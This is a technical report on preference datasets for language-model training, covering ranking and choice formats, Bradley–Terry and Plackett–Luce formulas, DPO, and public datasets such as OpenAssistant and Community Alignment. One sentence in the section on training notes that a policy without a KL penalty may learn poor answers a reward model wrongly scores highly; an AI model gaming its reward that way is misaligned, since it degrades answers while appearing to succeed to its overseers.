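# Preference datasets beyond pairwise comparisons: why they are scarce and how researchers build them

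## What a preference record contains and the forms it can take

A preference dataset consists of records, each with a prompt, two or more responses to it, and a judgment of which response is better. Developers use these datasets to train a language model toward answers people like, after it has learned to predict text from a very large corpus. The judgment may come from a paid annotator, a chatbot user, or another model. Tang and Feng (2025) observe in *Beyond Pairwise* that most training methods use judgments about two responses at a time, but an annotator who sees four responses could just as well pick the best one, rank them, or score each.

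Developers collect judgments because good answers take a lot of work to write. In supervised fine-tuning, they train a model to imitate people's written answers to prompts. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics behind the method, that qualities such as tone, politeness or creativity have no single correct answer to imitate, and that people often find it much easier to compare candidate answers than to write an ideal one.

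Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the comparisons to train a language model in two steps. Developers first train a reward model, usually a language model whose last layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number, to score responses people preferred higher than responses they rejected. Then the language model they want to improve writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (for years most often proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT established this method in 2022. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to skip the reward model and train the language model on the preference pairs themselves, an approach now known as DPO.

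Preference tuning is only one part of training today. The RLHF Book, a textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, describes it alongside two other stages: supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. Preference data is used for matters of style and judgment that no program can check.

### One prompt, six kinds of record

Suppose someone asks a model how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk, and the developers sample four responses. Response 1 gives six to seven minutes in boiling water, with a tip about cooling the egg afterwards. Response 2 is only the words "about six minutes". Response 3 gives the same time after two paragraphs on the history of breakfast. Response 4 recommends twelve minutes, which would produce a hard yolk. The responses to one prompt that an annotator judges together are called the candidate set,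 and K is the number of responses in it, here four. An annotator who thinks these responses are listed from best to worst could leave any of the following records.

| Format | What the record holds | Possible outcomes | Information at most | Pairs it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 1 beats 2 | 2 | 1 bit | 1 |
| Best-of-four choice | 1 | 4 | 2 bits | 3 |
| Top-2 ranking | 1, then 2 | 12 | 3.6 bits | 5 |
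| Full ranking | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 24 | 4.6 bits | 6 |
| Four ratings from 1 to 5 | 5, 4, 4, 1 | 625 | 9.3 bits | 5 here, 6 without ties |
| Thumbs-up on one response | 1 is good | 2 | 1 bit | 0 |

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and a label with N equally likely outcomes carries log₂ N bits. One can also count the orderings that a label leaves possible. Four responses have 24 possible orderings. Learning that response 1 beats response 2 leaves 12, a best-of-four choice leaves 6, a top-2 ranking leaves 2 and a full ranking leaves 1. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) similarly formalizes a partial ranking as the set of full orderings that agree with the positions the annotator revealed.

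The figure for ratings should be read with caution because many of the 625 combinations differ only in how high or low the annotator scores everything. If one keeps only the order of the four responses, including ties, 75 outcomes remain (about 6.2 bits). Unlike a ranking, ratings can also show how far apart the responses are. For example, a record of 5, 4, 4, 1 marks response 4 as much worse than the others. However, Stanford's *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a textbook on learning from human preferences, identifies calibration as a difficulty with rating scales. One annotator may give a 4 to a response that another would give a 3.

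In this report, non-pairwise data means preference data whose original judgments cover three or more responses to a prompt, whether as choices, rankings or ratings. The best-of-four choice, both rankings and the set of four ratings therefore count. The pairwise comparison does not, even if the annotator also records how strong the preference is. In *Preference Data*, the same textbook's chapter on collecting these records, Lambert describes a five-point scale running from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale without a tie that Anthropic used in early work. An eight-point rating can hold up to three bits of information, but Anthropic reduced each rating to a winner and a loser to train its reward model.

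The thumbs-up also falls outside, for a different reason. It rates a single response, so it does not show whether the user would have preferred another answer, and a thousand such ratings on a thousand different prompts yield no pairs. Developers can train on these ratings with algorithms designed for them, such as Kahneman–Tversky optimization, which Lambert mentions among the alternatives to comparison data.

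Every format that compares responses records a relative judgment. Lambert points out that the chosen response is often not correct, only better than the ones it was compared with. If the four responses had recommended twelve, fifteen, twenty and thirty minutes, the annotator could still have ranked them, and the record would have looked the same.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) collected best-of-four records for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, one of the first applications of the method to language models. They showed hired labelers four continuations or summaries of a text and asked them to pick the best. Each record held the prompt, the four responses and a number from 0 to 3 for the labeler's pick. About 5,000 records were enough to change the style of the model's prose, and the researchers used 60,000 for summaries.

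### The probability of a label

To learn from records like these, researchers need a formula that connects a hidden quality score to the labels people give. For pairs the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized in 1952. It gives the probability that an annotator prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

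Here $x$ is the prompt, $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to $x$, $e$ is the base of natural logarithms (about 2.718), and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference $z$ between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a larger difference moves the probability closer to 0 or 1.

The Plackett–Luce model extends the formula to a whole ranking by treating the ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best response from the candidate set, sets it aside, picks the best of those that remain, and goes on until one is left. At each stage the chance of picking a response is its share of the total of $e^{r}$ over the responses still available. With the responses numbered in the order in which the annotator ranked them, the probability of the ranking is

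$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

Here $\prod$ multiplies the results of the stages, $k$ is the stage number, and $\sum$ adds over the responses that remain at stage $k$. With K = 2 there is only one stage, and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. The first stage alone gives the probability of a best-of-K choice, and the first two stages together give the probability of a top-2 ranking.

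If the four egg responses have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the values of $e^{r}$ are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37, which add up to 11.48.

- Response 1 is the pick from all four with probability 7.39 / 11.48, or about 0.64.
- With response 1 gone, response 2 is the pick from the other three with probability 2.72 / 4.09, about 0.67.
- Response 3 then beats response 4 with probability 1 / 1.37, about 0.73.

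Multiplying the first two gives a probability of 0.43 for the top-2 ranking, and multiplying all three gives about 0.31 for the full order 1-2-3-4. That is the most likely of the 24 possible orders, but an annotator who behaves as the model assumes will produce a different one more than two-thirds of the time.

Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce give the same probability for any single pair. Under both, response 1 ranks above response 2 with probability 0.73, whatever else is in the candidate set. But the six pairs implied by a full ranking are not independent, so multiplying their Bradley–Terry probabilities gives 0.29 rather than the Plackett–Luce value of 0.31. The product is lower because six independent comparisons could also form a cycle (1 over 2, 2 over 3, 3 over 1), which is impossible in a ranking.

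Both formulas rest on the strong assumption that the odds between two responses stay the same whatever other responses are on the screen, a condition known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Fang and colleagues note that critics find it too restrictive and that statisticians keep it largely because it makes the mathematics tractable. The standard counterexample is a traveler who is indifferent between a car and a red bus. If a blue bus that is otherwise identical is added, the formula gives each of the three options a third, although the traveler presumably still takes the car half the time. The same can happen with text. If the sampling had produced a second copy of "about six minutes", the predicted chance that the annotator picks response 1 would drop from 0.64 to 0.52, even though nobody's opinion of it had changed. This problem cannot arise with a single pair, because there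 is no third response.

### How noise shrinks the information

The bit counts in the table are upper limits, which an annotator reaches only by reporting the true order every time. The worked example can be used to estimate how much information remains when annotators are as variable as the formula assumes. Suppose a developer knows that the four scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1 but not which response has which. Under the Plackett–Luce model, a full ranking then carries about 1.4 bits about the true order instead of 4.6. A best-of-four choice carries about 0.6 instead of 2, and a comparison of two responses drawn at random carries about 0.36 instead of 1. The ranking still carries the most information, but roughly 3.9 times as much as one comparison rather than the six times that a count of implied pairs would suggest.

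Two annotators who followed the formula with these scores would make the same best-of-four choice about 48% of the time, which is within the range Ziegler and colleagues measured between people. When the researchers chose among four texts themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with the hired labelers less often, 46% of the time on summaries and 38% on the task of continuing a text with positive sentiment.

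Some of that disagreement comes from carelessness and some from taste. An annotator who enjoys reading about the history of breakfast, for example, isn't wrong to rank response 3 first. Liu and colleagues describe two ways to model the difference. One multiplies the score gap by a reliability factor for each annotator, so that a less reliable annotator's labels are treated as closer to random. The other gives individuals or groups their own scores. The standard formula treats all annotators as interchangeable, which can bias the scores toward the preferences of whoever did the labeling.

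A label also carries little information when its outcome was nearly certain beforehand. Liu and colleagues calculate that, other things equal, the information a comparison adds to an estimate of the scores is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the first response wins. This comes to 0.20 for responses 1 and 2 of the example, and 0.05 for responses 1 and 4. Once a developer has a fair idea of the scores, paying another annotator to compare six minutes with twelve therefore adds very little.

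### From scores to training

Training a reward model means searching for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. For a pair in which annotators preferred $y_w$ (the winner) to $y_l$ (the loser), the quantity to minimize, called the loss, is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the dataset. If the reward model scores the winner 2 points above the loser, the loss is 0.13. If it has them the wrong way round by the same margin, the loss is 2.13, and training shifts the model's parameters to shrink it. Ziegler and colleagues did the same with their best-of-four records, using the logarithm of the first-stage Plackett–Luce probability.

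These formulas depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to the egg question would change no probability. Preference labels therefore do not fix the absolute level of a score or show whether a 2 on one prompt is as good as a 2 on another. Developers set the level by convention. For instance, Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model's outputs to an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

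In the reinforcement-learning step, the language model, which the literature calls the policy and writes $\pi_\theta$, has to earn high scores without straying too far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. Without the penalty, the policy may learn to write poor answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

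DPO follows from a piece of algebra on this objective. The policy that maximizes it gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Rafailov and colleagues solved that relation for the score:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response and is hopelessly expensive to compute, but it is the same for all responses to one prompt. Since the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the DPO loss, which is the reward-model loss with the policy's own log-probability ratios in place of the scores:

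$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big), \quad \text{where } s(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The score $s(y)$ of a response is above zero when the policy is more likely to write it than the reference model is. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the winner and halved that of the loser. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the default in the DPO experiments, the score gap is about 0.14 and the implied probability that the annotator prefers the winner is 0.53. The loss is still close to its value at a probability of 0.5, so training continues to widen the gap.

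The same cancellation works for a ranking of any length, and Rafailov and colleagues wrote out the Plackett–Luce version of the loss in an appendix. Their own experiments used pairs. In one, they sampled four completions for each of 25,000 film review openings and scored them with a sentiment classifier. The scores would have given them a full ranking of each set, but they turned each set into six pairs.

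## Why most preference data comes in pairs

Rafailov and colleagues were following common practice when they split their sets of four into pairs. In *Preference Packing*, Cho (2026) describes almost all open-source preference datasets as collections of pairs. Cho's method processes a shared prompt only once during training, and it saves more memory when there are more responses per prompt. Even so, the three public datasets in the main comparison all have two responses per prompt, and the only longer lists Cho cites belong to OpenAI's InstructGPT and Meta's Llama 3. Cho did not count datasets, so that description is an informed impression, but new releases fit it. For example, *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (October 2026) introduced 6,858 human judgments, 6,390 of them public, each comparing two websites built by AI agents.

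### Longer records stored as pairs

Some data now stored as pairs originally compared more than two responses. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) combined ten public datasets into a mixture made up entirely of pairs and used it to train a reward model. Other researchers have since used this data, known as the RLHFlow mixture.

| Source | Who judged | Prompts | Pairs | Pairs per prompt |
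|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 63,591 | 340,025 | 5.3 |
| UltraInteract | GPT-4 | 76,086 | 161,927 | 2.1 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 115,092 | 115,396 | 1.0 |
| SHP | People (Reddit votes) | 31,003 | 93,301 | 3.0 |
| CodeUltraFeedback | GPT-3.5 | 9,938 | 50,156 | 5.0 |
| HelpSteer | People | 8,592 | 37,131 | 4.3 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF-30K | People | 6,975 | 26,874 | 3.9 |
| Capybara | GPT-4 | 14,740 | 14,811 | 1.0 |
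| OpenOrca | GPT-4 | 6,791 | 6,926 | 1.0 |
| Argilla-Math | GPT-4 | 2,352 | 2,418 | 1.0 |

Dong and colleagues took every possible pair of responses to each prompt, except pairs with equal scores. UltraFeedback has four responses to each prompt, rated by GPT-4, so its 63,591 prompts could have given 381,546 pairs. The mixture includes 340,025 of them. The other 11% were ties or pairs the researchers filtered out. Their filters removed, among others, pairs with close scores, because such labels tend to be noisy.

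CodeUltraFeedback, a coding dataset built in much the same way, and HelpSteer, with up to four human-rated responses per prompt, also began as ratings. Together with UltraFeedback, they supply 427,312 of the mixture's 848,965 pairs, or about half. Ratings over several responses are less rare than they appear from the finished training files. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025), which describes experiments on the same mixture, lists UltraFeedback simply as 340,025 samples, and readers can't tell from that number that the data started as sets of four responses. None of the ten sources, however, began as rankings or best-of-K choices by human annotators.

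### From psychology to InstructGPT

Statistical models of paired comparisons are much older than language models. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that a person's impression of a thing varies from one occasion to the next, and that the distance between two things on a mental scale can be calculated from how often people pick one over the other. He assumed that these impressions follow a normal distribution. The Bradley–Terry model of 1952 uses the logistic function $\sigma$ instead and gives very similar probabilities.

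Paul Christiano and colleagues brought such comparisons to deep reinforcement learning in 2017. People watched two short clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the one with the better behavior. Dong and colleagues credit this work with popularizing the current framework, and cite it for the usual justification that people struggle to give accurate absolute ratings and find it easier to choose between two options. *Spectral Methods for Data Science*, a 2020 monograph, makes a similar point, but contrasts judging "two or a couple of items" with rating many. This is an argument against ratings, and it doesn't settle whether an annotator should see two responses or four.

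In OpenAI's early work on language models, Ziegler and colleagues first asked labelers to rate each text from 1 to 10, but ran into problems. Even good labelers differed in calibration, so the researchers had to normalize the scores. Many scores clustered around 7 and 8, so careless labelers could pass the quality checks by guessing those numbers. Scores also drifted as the model changed and labelers got used to its new output. The researchers then asked labelers to choose the best of four texts instead. They used four rather than two so that labelers would compare more texts for each prompt they read.

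OpenAI's next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), had labelers choose between two summaries of a Reddit post. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) typically showed labelers three summaries of a passage and asked for all three pairwise comparisons. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, to collect comparisons faster. The reward-model data covered 33,000 training prompts, which implies between 198,000 pairs (if every prompt had four responses) and 1.19 million (if every prompt had nine).

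Little of this multi-response data became public. Ziegler and colleagues released their code and some of their human labels. Ouyang and colleagues reported in their conference checklist that they had not included the data needed to reproduce their results or any new assets. OpenAI published the labeling instructions and samples of the models' output on public benchmarks, so other groups could copy the procedure but not train on the rankings.

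### What a longer list saves

Collecting lists instead of pairs saves reading time. Wu and colleagues estimated that a labeler takes 2.5 minutes to read a book passage of about 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it, so a single comparison takes four minutes. With three summaries per passage, the labeler reads the passage once and makes three comparisons, which should take 2.3 minutes each. They measured an even shorter time of 1.8 minutes.

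The researchers suggest two reasons for the extra saving. Labelers had already read each summary before comparing it a second time, and the third comparison often follows from the other two. If a labeler prefers A to B and B to C, we can infer that they prefer A to C. Three summaries have six possible orders, so the three comparisons together carry at most 2.58 bits rather than three. Even at 2.58 bits, a set of three takes about 2.1 minutes per bit, compared with four for a single pair.

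A developer gives up some variety to get the extra comparisons. At these speeds, 100 hours of labeling would cover 1,500 passages with one comparison each, or about 1,100 passages with 3,300 comparisons, so pairs would cover about a third more passages but yield less than half as many comparisons. Meta's researchers gave prompt diversity as their main reason for asking annotators for binary comparisons when they built Llama 2 in 2023. The reason is sound, because a reward model has to work on prompts it has never seen, and extra comparisons on an old prompt do little to improve it on new ones. But Meta left other formats to future work and didn't measure how much the additional prompts helped.

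The passages in that project were long and the summaries short, which favors lists, whereas chat prompts are often shorter than the answers. In the UltraFeedback pairs that Dong and colleagues counted, the average prompt has 162 tokens and the average response about 245, so an annotator would read about 650 tokens to judge one pair and 1,140 to rank four responses. In the egg example above, a ranking of four carried as much information as roughly 3.9 comparisons of random pairs. Annotators would have to read about 2,500 tokens to make that many comparisons on separate prompts. Counting only reading, the list is still more efficient by a factor of about 2.2, mostly because each response takes part in several comparisons.

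The same reuse helps during training. A response in a set of nine belongs to eight pairs, so a program that handles each pair separately processes it eight times. Ouyang and colleagues processed each response once and computed all 36 comparisons from the resulting scores. Cho also processes the prompt only once, by placing the responses one after another behind it and preventing each from influencing the others. On pairs, this change alone made training of a 72-billion-parameter model 1.53 times as fast. The method can slow training when responses are much longer than prompts, as they are for models that write out long chains of reasoning.

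### The effort of ordering similar responses

Annotators have to compare responses as well as read them. Sorting four responses by comparing two at a time takes up to five comparisons, and sorting nine takes up to 19. That is fewer than the six and 36 pairs the rankings imply, but the comparisons that remain include the hardest ones. An annotator ranking four responses has to decide the order of the two worst, which an annotator picking only the best can ignore.

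Close decisions are common because the responses usually come from the same model. Ziegler and colleagues saw significant disagreement even between labelers who shared an understanding of the task, particularly over similar outputs. They note that labelers often have to compare texts with different faults, such as an inaccurate summary and one that leaves out an important point. They suggest that asking people to describe or correct a problem might produce more agreement than asking which text is best.

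Many people choose an answer even when they have no real preference. Visitors to Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, can vote for either answer or declare a tie. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) found over 1,000 prompts in Arena's data that were only greetings, such as "hi there". Users picked a winner in 79% of these cases, though the answers often barely differed. A strict ranking of four answers to "hi there" would contain six such arbitrary choices, one for each pair, with nothing in the record to distinguish them from real preferences.

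Effort also depends on what people are judging. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* kept only votes on website comparisons from users who spent one to ten minutes trying out the sites. Comparing four sites instead of two would presumably have taken about twice as long. People can judge images at a glance, and Lambert notes that Midjourney and most other popular image generators show several results at once, and that companies use people's selections for training.

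### Agreement across formats

If longer lists made people much less careful, agreement between annotators should drop. Raw agreement percentages can't show whether this happens, because they fall as the number of possible answers grows, even when the annotators are equally skilled. The two imagined annotators from the egg example would agree on a random pair about 72% of the time, on the best of four 48% of the time, and on the full ranking only 16% of the time.

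A fairer measure subtracts the agreement expected from random guessing and divides the result by its maximum possible value, so that 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The last column below shows this measure for the published figures.

| Project | Judgment | Who agreed | Agreement | Chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Best of four summaries | Two researchers | 61% | 25% | 0.48 |
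| Ziegler and colleagues | Best of four summaries | Two hired labelers | 46% | 25% | 0.28 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Better of two summaries | Two researchers | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Better of two summaries | Researcher and labeler | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Rankings of four to nine | Two trained labelers | 72.6% | 50% | 0.45 |

(The earlier figure of 46% for researchers and labelers comes from the main text of the 2019 paper. In the fuller table of its appendix, 46% is the agreement between two labelers, and a researcher and a labeler agree 38% of the time.)

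OpenAI researchers judging summaries agreed about equally well in both formats, at 0.48 for the best of four and 0.46 for pairs. The raw figures have margins of error of four or five percentage points, and the summaries came from different models, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference. But it gives no evidence that reading four texts made careful judges less consistent. The low agreement among hired labelers in 2019 more likely reflects weak supervision. Ziegler and colleagues collected labels while the model was training, which made it hard to catch poor work in time. Stiennon and colleagues instead sent out large batches, trained the labelers in detail and answered their questions in a shared chat room, and agreement rose sharply.

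The InstructGPT figure is harder to interpret because the paper does not explain how the researchers calculated agreement. The table lists it on the assumption that they counted pairs within rankings. If so, people ranking up to nine responses agreed about as often as people comparing two, and did so on a much wider range of tasks.

None of these projects had the same people rank a set of responses and also judge its pairs separately, which would be the direct test. Wu and colleagues came closer for ratings by collecting scores from 1 to 7 alongside their comparisons. A reward model trained to predict the scores was about as accurate as one trained on the comparisons, which suggests that the trouble with ratings in 2019 was at least partly a problem of managing labelers. Older research on surveys of people's values also supports this. According to *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a 1985 study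 found that rankings and ratings capture overall preference about equally well but pick up different aspects of it, and a 2000 study found that forced rankings separate the items more clearly. These findings may not carry over to long texts, since the items in such surveys are usually a few words each.

### Two answers side by side

Much preference data now comes from people who are mainly trying to get an answer. Arena shows its users responses from two models side by side. In a public release of 135,634 votes from April to July 2025, Jung and colleagues found that the left and right answers won almost equally often (35.8% and 36.7%), and the rest were ties or votes that both were bad. Lambert describes ChatGPT occasionally showing two answers and asking which is better. A third or fourth long answer would mean more scrolling for users who never signed up to label data, and more computation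 for the company.

Collecting preferences during a conversation favors picking one answer over ranking several. Lambert reproduces the interface from Anthropic's early work, in which a labeler chats with a model and chooses between two answers. When labelers give a preference at every turn, the conversation normally continues from the chosen answer. If there were more answers, the order of the losing ones would not affect what happens next, and the labeler would have to wait for the model to write them all. HH-RLHF was collected this way. It contains over 160,000 pairs, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* identifies it as the first open, general-purpose preference dataset with human labels. Researchers who wanted public human data in 2022 therefore started with pairs.

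### Training code that expects a winner and a loser

Once pairs became the common format, researchers designed their methods around them. Dong and colleagues define a source of preferences as a function that takes a prompt and exactly two responses and returns a winner. Software for DPO usually expects each record to have one chosen and one rejected response. A team that publishes rankings must therefore convert them to pairs or leave every user to do it. The RLHFlow mixture is an example of rankings converted before publication.

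Researchers split larger comparisons into pairs more out of habit than mathematical necessity. Ziegler and colleagues trained directly on best-of-four choices, and the DPO paper includes a loss for whole rankings. Splitting can also cause overfitting, in which a model begins to memorize its training examples and does worse on new ones. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from their rankings into one large dataset, their reward model overfitted after a single pass. Each response appeared in up to eight pairs, so one pass over the data amounted to several passes over the same text.

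They fixed this by keeping all pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses into one update. Lambert points out that without the averaging, a prompt with nine responses would also count six times as much as a prompt with four, because it produces 36 pairs instead of 6. Someone who downloads a flattened mixture and shuffles it can run into both problems, because each UltraFeedback prompt appears about five times.

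How much information the conversion loses is a separate question, which depends on the training method as well as the data.

### Data that goes out of date

Developers prefer on-policy data, in which the responses come from the model they are training or a close relative, because a reward model trained on one model's responses may score another's inaccurately. Responses can shift a lot even within a single training run. Dong and colleagues cite an Anthropic run from 2022 in which the new model's probability for a response was, on average, more than $e^{25}$ (about 72 billion) times the original model's. For a response of 200 tokens, this is equivalent to making each token about 13% more likely.

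Companies therefore collect preference data repeatedly, and Lambert mentions 14 stages for Llama 2. Each new model makes the older labels less useful, so a ranking dataset that was expensive to build in 2022 would be a poor match for a model trained today, even if its owner released it. Lambert adds that the need for on-policy data is not well documented, and that the best balance between human and AI labels for current models is unknown.

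On-policy collection makes full rankings even harder to produce, because annotators must order every response, and responses from a single model tend to be more alike than responses from different models. A team that must collect new labels every few weeks also has good reason to keep a format its annotators and software already handle. But on-policy collection does not by itself explain the choice of two responses, since it applies equally to lists.

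### Cost and contracts

Human preference data takes a lot of time and money to collect in any format. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours of labelers' time for their summaries, and much of their own. Lambert, writing from the buyer's side, puts a smaller contract with a data company at about $500,000. The data typically arrives in weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer can expect to discard much of the early data while both sides work out the instructions, and hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. A team whose training system isn't ready by then keeps paying for labels on responses from a model it no longer trusts. Lambert suspects that millions of dollars' worth of such data is never used to train a final model.

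Buyers who want to share their preference data may not be allowed to, because the default contract terms often prohibit open release, according to Lambert. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have published all the human preference data behind it and explained how they gathered it. Among recent releases, Nvidia's HelpSteer series has the largest sets of human preferences.

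These obstacles keep human data of every kind private, so public datasets are a poor guide to what companies collect. InstructGPT's rankings are known only because OpenAI described them in a paper, and other developers may hold similar collections they have never mentioned. Academic and volunteer projects usually can't pay for human labels at all. Dong and colleagues wanted new preferences for each version of their model but considered human feedback infeasible for open projects, so they trained a model on the ten public datasets and used it to pick the preferred responses.

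## Public datasets in which people ranked or chose among several responses

A few groups have had the volunteers or money to collect human judgments on longer lists of responses, and have published the results. The oldest of these datasets comes from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open chatbot, and is described in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023). The largest is Meta's Community Alignment, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI published the rankings from a survey, known as Collective Alignment 1, alongside *Collective alignment* (2025), and released criteria from the same survey with *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026).

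Three more datasets are borderline. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) contains designers' judgments of images, and *SP-Rank* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2026) contains human rankings of things other than model responses. NADA, which Sencar, Beka and colleagues introduce in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), consists of pairs built from judgments of several responses. There may be others, especially among datasets released in 2026.

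| Dataset | Judges | Candidate set | Record | Size | Languages | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, second release | Volunteers | Two or more replies, mostly by people | Merged ranking | 13,854 finished trees, 135,174 messages | 28, mainly English and Spanish | Public, Apache 2.0 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 paid annotators, five countries | Four model responses per turn | Best-of-four choice, often with a reason | 233,319 choices | English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi | Public |
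| Collective Alignment 1 | About 1,000 people, 19 countries | Four model responses | Full ranking, reasons, rated criteria | 1,078 prompts | English | Public |
| CoVal | The same people | The same responses | Rated criteria | 986 prompts, about 15,000 criteria | English | Public |
| TASTE | Ten professional designers | Four images, two at a time | Six pairs merged into a ranking | 3,600 rankings | English | Public |
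| SP-Rank | 1,152 crowd workers | Four or five countries, films or paintings | Choices or rankings, most with a prediction | 12,384 records | English | Public |
| NADA | Seven experts | Usually three model responses | Three-level label for each response | 5,386 pairs, 2,243 prompts | Arabic, English | Promised on publication |

"Public" means that anyone can download the data. It doesn't settle what they may do with it, so commercial users should check the terms.

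### Volunteers ranking one another's replies

In OpenAssistant, one volunteer wrote an opening prompt, several others answered it as the assistant, and others replied to those answers as the user, so each conversation branched into a tree. Volunteers also ranked the assistant's replies to the same message from best to worst. They saw two or more replies at a time, so some of these rankings are only pairwise comparisons.

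More than 13,500 volunteers contributed to OpenAssistant's first release. It has 161,443 messages in 66,497 trees, but only 10,968 trees were complete, and 52,159 consist of a single prompt that had not yet been selected by lottery to receive answers. The second release, *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*, has 13,854 complete trees, with data up to November 5, 2023. English makes up 48% of its messages and Spanish 21%, while Bengali and Swedish have one message each. LAION, the nonprofit behind the project, describes OASST2 as the final version.

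Several volunteers ranked each set of replies, and they often disagreed. Kilcher and colleagues merged their rankings with a variant of Tideman's method, a voting rule that also goes by the name of ranked pairs. In its standard form the rule has three steps:

1. For every pair of replies, count how many people ranked each one higher.
2. Sort the pairs from the most lopsided result to the closest.
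3. Go down the list and accept each result, unless it contradicts the ones already accepted.

Suppose nine volunteers rank replies A, B and C. Four choose the order A-B-C, three choose B-C-A, and two choose C-A-B. B then beats C by 7 to 2, A beats B by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. These results form a cycle. The rule accepts the first two and discards the third, so the merged ranking is A-B-C, even though five of the nine volunteers preferred C to A.

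The published files give only each reply's position in the merged ranking, starting from 0. In the example, the positions 0, 1 and 2 don't show that A and C were nearly tied, or that the group was split three ways. Labels for qualities such as creativity come with a count of the people who gave them, but the ranks don't. Researchers therefore can't use these rankings to model disagreement between annotators.

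The other main limit is that people wrote most of the replies. The first release has 69,614 assistant messages, and at most 8,576 of them came from models, so people wrote at least 87%. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT's reward model on rankings of its own model's output, but Kilcher and colleagues trained theirs on rankings of human writing and then used it to score a model's responses, so the training data was far from on-policy. Compared with supervised fine-tuning alone, adding reinforcement learning raised a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model's Elo rating on a chat benchmark from 979 to 1,068 but lowered its score on a coding test from 20% to 15%. The researchers suspect that the human-written replies explain part of the gap between these results and the more uniform gains OpenAI had reported. They had planned to test this by ranking their own models' responses.

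The volunteers weren't typical chatbot users either. In a survey of 270 contributors, 89% identified as male and the median age was 26. Kilcher and colleagues recruited respondents through the project's chat server, so the survey probably overrepresented the most active contributors. But a small number of very active people also produced a large share of the data.

### One choice among four at every turn

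Meta hired its annotators through a data-labeling company, which paid them between $28 and $90 an hour depending on country and education. They held conversations of two to four turns with a model. At every turn they saw four responses and picked only the one they personally preferred, although the instructions told them to "rank" the responses.

Zhang and colleagues report 233,319 "comparisons" in the dataset, each of which is almost certainly one choice among four responses rather than a pair, as the word usually implies. The median annotator completed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons, about 2.6 per conversation, which fits one comparison per turn. If the researchers had counted the three pairs that each choice implies, every conversation would contain at least six comparisons. They seem to have counted the same way for PRISM, whose participants scored each response on a slider. They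 list 27,172 comparisons, close to the 27,437 responses that *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) marks as the highest-rated in their set.

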